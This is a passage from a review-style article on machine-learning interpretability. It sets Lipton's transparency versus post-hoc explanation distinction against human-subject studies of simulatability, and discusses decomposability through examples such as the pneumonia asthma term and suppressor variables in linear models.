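# Transparency and post-hoc explanation as two definitions of model interpretability

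## What the 2016 split was meant to settle

In machine learning, a model is interpretable if people can understand it. Researchers agree on little beyond that. They have applied the word to formulas short enough to work through by hand, to heat maps that mark which pixels of a photograph most affected a classifier's answer, and to sentences that one program produces to justify the output of another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, sorted these uses into two groups. Transparency means understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Post-hoc explanation means getting useful information out of a trained model, whether or not that information shows how the model works. By 2019, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter) described the pair as the two broad aims recognised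 in the literature.

### Models and their parameters

In machine learning, a model is a function learned from data that turns an input into a prediction. Lipton considered only supervised learning, where each input in the data is paired with a known output, such as a CT scan with a label for whether it shows a tumour. A training algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions closely match the known outputs. The developer then runs the model on a test set of examples not used in training and reports how often it is right.

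The simplest kind is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers, a linear model for diabetes might look like this:

score = −6 + 0.04 × blood glucose + 0.05 × body mass index − 0.2 × weekly exercise sessions

The four numbers are the parameters, and the three measurements are the features, or input variables. A patient with a glucose reading of 130, a body mass index of 30 and three exercise sessions a week scores 0.1. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions, converts this score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives about 52 percent.

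A decision tree consists of a series of questions, such as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Each answer leads to another question, until the path ends at a prediction. The questions and cut-off values are set during training. A single tree often predicts less well than competing models, so practitioners pool the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees.

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, as the diabetes formula does, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The results become the inputs to the next layer, and so on to the output. The parameters are again weights, but there may be millions of them, and those in the middle layers multiply quantities that no designer chose or named.

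### Two senses of "black box"

People who call a model a black box may mean that it is too complicated to follow. In an April 2015 KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton wrote that we can give such a model an input and observe its output, but cannot reason about what happened in between. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to functions whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values.

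Or they may mean that the owner keeps it secret. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) list the exposure of trade secrets as a drawback of both publishing a system's code and sharing a model that people could read.

A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is complex, and either can be true without the other. If a clinic refused to publish the diabetes formula above, the formula would be a black box to the patient, and publishing it would fix that at once. If a company publishes a large network's code and all its weights, the network is no longer secret but is as complex as before, because, as Kim and Doshi-Velez point out, available code need not be readable. The word "transparency" also has two meanings. In their article it covers the release of data, process and software. Lipton, who was disputing claims about complexity, uses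 it to mean understanding, which a person may lack even with the whole file.

### The word before 2016

The 2015 post started from the popular belief that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. Lipton measured the belief's popularity crudely, by counting search results. "Neural network black box" returned 2,410,000 and "logistic regression black box" returned 600,000, and most of the logistic regression pages mentioned it only as the readable alternative. He doubted that the belief holds for models of realistic size. A sentence may fairly summarize a three-feature formula, but a model with a million features may spread its evidence over all of them, and then describing only the few largest weights misrepresents the model. Weights can mislead even when there are few of them. One would expect sugar intake to have a positive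 weight in a diabetes model, but if the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, training will shift the weight there.

Researchers who built readable models had a term of their own, intelligibility. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, studied generalized additive models, which replace each weight of a linear model with a curve:

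prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each curve depends on one feature and may take any shape. They argued that users can easily interpret the model because no feature's effect depends on another's. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added a small number of terms for pairs of features, because the plain version was much less accurate than complex models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) classified types of models by this standard. They counted logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and single decision trees as intelligible, and boosted trees, random forests (both large combinations of trees) and neural nets as usually not. They added that making a model intelligible often means giving up accuracy, a claim that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later disputed.

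Other researchers used "interpretability" for work that explained a model without changing it. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) recommended explaining any model from outside, by training a simple model on its predictions, altering its inputs to see how the output changes, or both. Neither method requires looking at the model's parameters. So by 2016 some researchers called a model interpretable because people could follow its workings, while others applied the term to explanations of models whose workings nobody could follow.

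### Lipton's objection

Both groups met in New York on 23 June 2016 at a one-day workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Caruana was an invited speaker, Ribeiro's group argued for model-agnostic methods, and Lipton presented his paper. The organisers included Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM (ICML, 2016). The papers appear in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016).

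Lipton objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what made them so. Either everyone already agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term had no settled meaning. His reading of the literature suggested the second, since papers gave different, sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting interpretability and attributed it to different properties. He revised the text in 2017, and in 2018 two magazines of the Association for Computing Machinery, *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*, published it for a wider readership. In the *Communications* version, Lipton (2018) argued more sharply that claims of interpretability have a quasi-scientific character without a definition.

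Lipton first considered why people want interpretability. The usual measures of a model need only its predictions and the right answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures miss. If that were easy to write as a mathematical function, the developer would build it into training. A hiring model ought to weigh productivity, ethics and legality, but nobody knows how to write the function that scores ethics. Lipton illustrated the limits of test-set accuracy with a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels every orange thing a basketball would do very well on held-out photographs from the same set, and its accuracy would not reveal that it relies on color.

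The argument explains why the demand exists, but it does not show that interpretation is the only way to meet it. Lipton thought that better training objectives and performance measures could close part of the gap for some problems.

Lipton found four aims behind the demand for interpretability and added a fifth, fairness, when he revised the paper. His most useful reading of trust is confidence that the model will serve the real goal under real conditions. Confidence in its accuracy is not enough, since a test set already supplies that. Causality is the hope that a model's learned associations, such as one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causes for scientists to test. Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when circumstances change, including when its own use changes them. For example, a pneumonia model from Caruana's group could have led doctors to treat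 some patients less aggressively. Informativeness means helping a person make a decision, as when a diagnostic program shows a doctor similar past cases. Fair and ethical decision-making requires knowing, for example, whether predictions of reoffending discriminate by race, which people cannot learn from an accuracy figure.

These aims require different information. The similar cases give the doctor what she needs, though she may know nothing about how the program works. A bank that worries about loan applicants raising their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits needs to know which inputs the score depends on and how easily applicants can change them.

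### Two questions

Lipton then sorted the properties and techniques into two groups according to two questions. Transparency concerns "how does the model work?", and he divided it into three levels: simulatability (of the entire model), decomposability (of its individual parts) and algorithmic transparency (of the training procedure). Post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and comes in four kinds: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations (of what the model depends on near a single input) and explanations by example. The workshop text listed three kinds of post-hoc explanation and put what he later called local explanations under visualisation. He did not regard the division between the two groups as absolute.

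His best argument that the groups really differ is that humans are interpretable when judged by post-hoc explanation but not when judged by transparency. We readily give reasons for what we do, and some researchers had suggested that this makes human decision-makers interpretable. But nobody can step through a brain's calculations or say what each part of it represents, and the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that produces the explanation.

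The split divides the popular belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks into several claims, not all of them true. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack. However, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be as hard to take in as a network, and one that uses heavily processed inputs may have weights with no plain meaning. Networks do better on some kinds of post-hoc explanation because they learn internal representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable must first define the term. He thought transparency could then be shown directly, but that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

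### Definition by test

Eight months after the workshop, its co-organiser Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed another approach. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) kept a single definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", and addressed how to measure it. In their view, researchers were relying on knowing interpretability when they saw it. Some assumed that a system must be interpretable somehow because it had proved useful in an application, while others declared a class of models interpretable and optimised within that class. Neither practice helps determine, for example, whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

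Their account of why people need interpretability is close to Lipton's. They think the need comes from incompleteness, which means that the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. In their view, explanation is unnecessary when the problem statement is complete enough. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance, where errors do little harm or people trust the system after long study and use.

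They propose three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. If an explanation should help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers watch doctors diagnose with it and check whether they catch more errors. The baseline is how well explanations written by people help other people with the same task.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They may choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).
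- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few parameters a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim would mostly reserve this for stand-ins that earlier experiments with people have validated.

To connect the levels of evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, from which statistical methods could identify the factors that make explanations work. They acknowledge that filling the table would take a lot of effort, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

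The two proposals differ in the evidence they require. Lipton thought one could establish transparency by looking at the model, while Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept a class of models as interpretable only after testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim seem to be right about this, because how many weights a person can keep in mind is a fact about people, and Lipton offered estimates of it without an experiment.

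One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests asks people which of two explanations they prefer. This rewards plausible explanations, and Lipton had warned that explanations optimised to please may mislead. In the 2018 version of his paper, he added that researchers were avoiding the question of correctness by asking people what they liked. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is a better test because the actual output determines whether they were right. But someone might predict a model's outputs well from a good summary without knowing its mechanism, so a high score does not distinguish transparency from post-hoc explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim intended this, because they wanted a test that does not depend on whether the explanation is the model itself or something added afterwards. However, in their 2021 article on accountability, they put inherently interpretable models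 and post-hoc inspection under separate headings, with different benefits and limits for each.

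## Simulatability, or whether a person can run the model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The diabetes formula is simulatable because a person can multiply the three measurements by their weights, subtract 6 and get 0.1 by hand. In the strictest sense, a person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once, which favours small models. This fits the common claim that the lasso, which trains linear models and sets many weights to exactly zero, gives more interpretable results than methods that keep every weight.

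Lipton did not define "reasonable time", but he argued that because human cognition is limited, estimates of it could differ by only several orders of magnitude. That range is wide, since a week is about ten thousand minutes, but it still excludes large networks. A million multiplications at ten seconds each would take a person nearly four months without a break.

Lipton also noticed that a very large model can need little computation for a single prediction. He therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

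### Counting the steps

Suppose a clinic uses a rule list to decide whether to order a chest X-ray. A nurse asks, in order, whether the patient has coughed for more than three weeks, lives with someone who has tuberculosis, or has lost more than five kilograms. The clinic orders an X-ray at the first yes and otherwise does not. The nurse asks at most three questions and could memorize the list. Researchers have proposed lists about this short for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again.

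A balanced decision tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 questions and ends in 1,024 leaves, but each patient answers only ten questions. The nurse could trace a patient's path on a printed copy in a minute or two, but she could not keep the whole tree in mind. Another level would double the number of leaves and add one question to each path.

A linear model uses every weight in every prediction, so the work grows with the model's size. With 500 inputs, one prediction takes 500 multiplications and 500 additions, or almost three hours at ten seconds a step. By comparison, in a neural network with five inputs, a middle layer of three units and one output, each middle unit needs five multiplications, five additions and one comparison with zero, and the output needs six more steps.

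| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| List of three rules | 3 questions | 3 at most |
| Balanced tree of depth 10 | 1,023 questions | 10 |
| Linear model with 500 inputs | 501 parameters | 1,000 |
| Network with three middle units | 22 parameters | 39 |

Lipton claimed that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The count supports this, since the network needs about a twenty-fifth of the linear model's arithmetic. Whether the network is also simpler than the tree depends on whether simulatability is judged by the total size of the model or by the computation needed for a prediction.

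However, the type of model still matters in a way that this count doesn't capture. If one of the 500 inputs changes, the linear model's new score is the old score plus the change times that input's weight. In the network, the same change passes through all three middle units and may switch some of them on or off. Someone who has worked out one case can therefore work out similar cases quickly with the linear model, but has to start again with the network.

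### People running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's yes-or-no answer for a given input, and then to say what the answer would be after a small change to that input. Their example of someone who needs both skills is a defence attorney, who may want to check that a client's risk score is correct and to argue about how much a small difference in the client's record would change it.

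Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. The tree was a flow chart. The logistic regression was a worksheet with blanks where people multiplied across and added down, and the network used the same kind of worksheet with one page per layer. For the changed input, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers balanced the answers so that guessing would be right half the time on either question. They analysed responses from the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried.

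| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest. On the first question, there was no evidence that logistic regression was easier to run than the network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so alike. After the change, people did no better than chance on the network but still did fairly well on the regression. This is to be expected if a single weight is enough to answer the question for the regression but not for the network. The scores are also low for models that practitioners routinely call interpretable. Even though the trees had at most five inputs, nearly a quarter of people got the first answer wrong.

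Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict these failures for any type of model. They counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input, including arithmetic and true-or-false checks. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. In their example, an input that reaches its answer at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and one that goes to depth 10 in the same tree takes 32. This count measures Lipton's second subtype, the work for a single prediction, and does not depend on the size of the rest of the tree.

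People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. The result for accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees and showed no clear trend for the other two types. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers tentatively suggested that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations. But only networks were that large, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about networks. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them when a pilot study showed how long people were taking.

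Slack and colleagues concluded that the popular ranking of trees and logistic regression above networks held for the models and displays they used. This does not contradict Lipton, whose claim was about unwieldy trees and high-dimensional linear models, because the study did not have participants run a logistic regression with 500 inputs. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier studies of decision sets (collections of if-then rules), with 900 participants in total. More complicated logic slowed those participants down but did not clearly make them less accurate.

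Experiments like these are expensive, and researchers comparing many models still tend to judge simulatability by model size instead. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method to one of Lipton's three levels of transparency. They classed decision trees as simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. To keep the trees simulatable, they limited the depth to six, or at most 64 leaves. One tree method, which looks for the smallest tree that predicts well, produced much smaller trees than the standard method with only slightly worse predictions, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

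Billa and colleagues say they did not try to measure interpretability because no accepted measure exists. Their depth limit is reasonable given Slack and colleagues' results for trees, though no one tested it with people. Assigning a whole method to one level is harder to defend. They put the lasso under decomposability, but a lasso model with three nonzero weights is easier for a person to run than a tree with 64 leaves.

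### Knowing the formula and using it well

People usually want to run a model to make better use of its predictions, for example by relying on them when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple, visible models help people do this, in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

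Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The design had two factors. The model used either two features or eight, and participants could either see its coefficients or not. The two-feature version was:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, such as its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. The researchers fixed the coefficients and rounded the results so that everyone saw the same predictions and only the presentation of the model differed. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

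The last two apartments were included to expose the model's errors. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula priced it at $1,190,000. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw all eight coefficients did worst of the four groups, worse even than those who saw no coefficients. This result is less favorable to linear models than the one from Slack and colleagues' worksheets. Participants could have done the eight multiplications, but they only had to guess, and seeing all the coefficients evidently did not help.

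People who were better at guessing the model's predictions did not use the model better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the estimates of people with the visible two-feature model were not significantly closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-feature model (t = 0.67, p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely. People with any of the models estimated prices more accurately than a group that had none, but they would have done better by copying the model's prediction. On the invented apartment, where they should have overruled the model, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). There was no such difference on the real apartment with two bathrooms.

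The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same for guessing (t = −10.41), following the model (t = 0.49, p = 0.626) and the invented apartment (p < 0.001).

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's prediction as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Showing people a simple model again made no significant difference to how far they followed it. But this time the people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the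 model's mistakes.

The researchers thought that the coefficients had distracted people in the earlier experiments from noticing how odd the apartments were, and that pricing the apartments first had prevented this. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already stated, because people who guessed the model's inflated price accurately had just written it down. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the distraction explanation. It used only the two-feature model and left out the guessing step to remove the anchor. Half the participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

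Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's bad predictions than people who didn't, for both odd apartments in this experiment (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, their estimates improved and no longer differed significantly from those of people who hadn't seen the coefficients (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, because a message pointing out the oddity would help people notice it whatever had kept them from doing so. The display was also simple, with only two coefficients and a subtraction. Before the first experiment, the researchers had raised another possibility, that people follow a model more readily when they can see how it reaches its answer. It is clearer that people who could see a simple formula were worse at catching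 its worst errors, which was the result in three of the four experiments.

The same experiments also show that visible coefficients can help people find a model's faults. The researchers read the formula, saw that it would put an unreasonable price on extra bathrooms, and designed their test apartments around that weakness. They say this would have been harder with a black box. However, the formula hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. These participants were laypeople working with a single kind of model, and a professional valuer might behave differently.

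### Simulation as a test of explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulation as a way to evaluate any explanation, including one of a model too complex for a person to run. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adopted this broader sense, in which a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. The person doesn't have to work through the model's parameters and calculations, and may instead guess from an impression formed by studying examples and explanations.

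They found that earlier tests had made the model's output too easy to guess. Some showed people an explanation and then asked for the model's output on the same input, though many explanations state the output or strongly hint at it. None of the earlier tests measured how well people did with the same examples but no explanations. Since models are usually right, a person could also score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

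Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the explained ones, and balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong. Their neural networks predicted whether a movie review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and tried again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output on an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its prediction on the original input.

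They compared five methods of explanation, and two gave clear improvements. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from an average baseline of 71 percent (p = 0.014), but by only one point on the movie reviews. A method based on comparison with typical examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points from a baseline of 63 percent (p = 0.032), but did not help in the forward test. The other changes were small or too uncertain to count as improvements.

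Even the two successes call for caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and at a 5 percent significance threshold chance alone would produce one success on average. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve their predictions.

Some of the weak results may be due to people's difficulty remembering explanations until the test, a problem Hase and Bansal reported. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduces this problem by alternating practice with test questions. It also reviews an earlier study of a program that answers questions about pictures, in which highlighting the parts of the picture that mattered to the program did not help people predict its answers.

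*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the person with a program trained on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and measures how well the program predicts. The researchers checked this method against studies of people on three uses of explanations, taking the results for forward simulation from Hase and Bansal. The program did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't, so researchers can use it to discard bad explanations before recruiting anybody. But its success shows only that an explanation contains the needed information. A program can extract information from 500 weights as easily as from five, while Lipton's definition depends on the limits of human cognition, which the program doesn't share.

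In Hase and Bansal's study, students predicted about two-thirds of the model's answers correctly before they saw any explanations, when they knew nothing about its mechanism. Lipton's definition would require a person to work through a network's weights, but someone who has recovered a short formula from the network can predict its answers without doing so and knows a good deal about its mechanism.

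Working through every step doesn't guarantee much understanding either. Slack and colleagues trained their models on artificial data, with meaningless inputs called a, b, c, d and e, so that no participant would have an advantage from knowing the subject. More than three-quarters of the participants still got the right answer from the decision tree, though none could have said whether its questions were sensible.

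## Decomposability, or whether each part has a meaning

Decomposability, Lipton's second test, requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning of its own. A decision tree passes if each of its questions matches a plain description. The tree in Slack and colleagues' experiment is simulatable but fails this test, because its inputs, a to e, have no such meaning. Lipton suggested that the weights of a linear model could also have a plain meaning, as the strength of the association between each input and the outcome, but he warned against accepting that reading blindly.

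Later surveys adopted the definition but disagree on how it relates to simulatability. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three levels of transparency as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Slack's tree is a counterexample. A model can also be decomposable without being simulatable. For example, a linear model with 500 plainly named inputs is too big to keep in mind, though each of its parts may be clear. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, class linear models as decomposable when they have too many inputs to simulate.

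### Inputs that people cannot read

Decomposability requires the inputs to be understandable too, so some very simple models are not decomposable. Suppose a bank protects its customers by renaming the columns of its lending data V1 to V28, and someone trains a linear model on five of them. A loan applicant could do the arithmetic but would not know what the term 0.7 × V14 means. Restoring the column names would make the term understandable without changing any of the model's parameters.

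Heavily engineered inputs can make a model less decomposable. To predict which hospital patients will get worse, an engineer might replace the hourly heart rate with its slope over six hours divided by its variability over the previous day. This input has an exact definition, but few doctors could say whether a weight of 0.3 on it is reasonable. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need such inputs to match neural networks, which work on raw or lightly processed data, so choosing between decomposability and algorithmic transparency can mean giving up one or the other. The networks' inputs are easier to understand, but their calculations usually are not, partly because one unit in a middle layer may respond to several unrelated things.

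### What a reader can get from each term

In a linear model, each weight is the change in the score when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. In the invented diabetes formula, a glucose reading of 130 adds 5.2 points and three exercise sessions subtract 0.6. In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so ten more units of glucose add 0.4 to the score and multiply the odds of diabetes by about 1.5, however much the patient weighs or exercises.

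A generalized additive model has a curve for each input instead of a weight. For yes-or-no questions, the values of the curves and a constant usually add up to the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. The reader finds an input's value on the horizontal axis of its graph and reads the contribution off the vertical axis. In Caruana and colleagues' model of pneumonia deaths, age contributes about −0.27 up to 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. A linear model would use the same slope for all ages.

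The data cannot determine the height of each curve, because adding 1 to every value of one curve and subtracting 1 from every value of another leaves all the predictions unchanged. Caruana and colleagues therefore adopted a convention, shifting each curve until it averaged zero over the training patients. A positive value then means more risk than average, and an expert can delete a term without biasing the predictions as a whole.

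Their model also has terms for pairs of inputs, which they drew as heat maps. In the map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that common training methods produce pair terms with contours too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. He restricted every pair term to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

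### The asthma term

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset their AUC (the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

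The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides, *Transparent ML*, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

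The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or a positive number.

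Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. Their additive model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pair terms. On these data, this readable model was at least as accurate as random forests and logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 and 0.843 respectively. Its asthma term again lowered predicted risk, and an expert could delete or redraw the term.

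The graphs also revealed problems that had not shown up in the rules. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered predicted risk, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, credits the readable model with the discovery and adds that the 1990s network had probably learned these patterns without anyone noticing. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Someone had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured, and the data contained no rates between 40 and 120.

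This kind of inspection gets harder as the number of terms grows. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on almost 200,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. That was too many to look through, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning, the largest contribution came from 40 earlier inpatient visits. Sorting makes a single prediction readable, but a harmful term that matters only for rare patients could easily go unnoticed.

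### A role in the model and a truth about the world

Anyone who reads the asthma term can be certain that a history of asthma lowers the model's score by a fixed amount, because the term does nothing else. A reader might also infer that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, which is false. Decomposability guarantees only that readers can see what the term does in the model.

Whether the term is a fault depends on the model's use. In the later slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients usually get, while a hospital is deciding what care to give.

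Even the sign of a weight can depend on which other inputs the developer included. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The invented numbers below show how this happens with age.

| Age group | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
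| 65 and over | 96 of 800 (12%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

A linear model that has only vaccination as an input, with risk in percentage points, comes out as

risk = 6 + 4 × vaccinated

Adding an input for being 65 or over gives

risk = 4 − 2 × vaccinated + 10 × older

The weight on vaccination changed from +4 to −2, although the people and the vaccine stayed the same. In this example, older people catch flu more often and are also more likely to be vaccinated, so vaccination partly stands in for age in the first model.

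Each weight accurately describes its own model. The first model would be a reasonable way to forecast cases if vaccination status were the only information available, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. The second model is a better guide for that person, though adding an input for weak immunity might change the weight again. Caruana and colleagues gave the same warning about their pneumonia curves, some of which would change if they added or removed inputs and retrained.

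### A large weight on an input with no signal

The vaccination weight was at least tied to a real difference in flu rates. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that an input can get a large weight even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose one channel of a brain recording picks up the signal of interest s, such as whether the person is in a certain experimental condition, together with a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Another channel picks up only the heartbeat:

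x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly (x₁ − x₂ = s), so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. In the invented readings below, channel 1 is higher in the recording without the signal, so using it alone would be misleading.

| Recording | Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
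| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. Its weight is as large as the weight on x₁, but x₂ by itself contains no information about the signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the other had a correlation of 0.04, yet the best classifier gave the uninformative channel twice the weight. Together the two channels reached a correlation of 0.92.

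So Lipton's suggested reading of a weight, as the strength of an association, fails for suppressors. The weight on x₂ still has a clear meaning, which is that it subtracts the heartbeat, and some purposes require that meaning. For example, if the electrode for channel 2 failed and sent zeros, an engineer could correctly predict from the weights that the heartbeat would contaminate the output. But a surgeon who used the weights to decide which brain tissue to spare could cut in the wrong place.

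Haufe and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the model. A classifier is a backward model, which works from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal produces the measurements, so its parameters do show where the signal is present. For linear models they gave a conversion, which for a single output y is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

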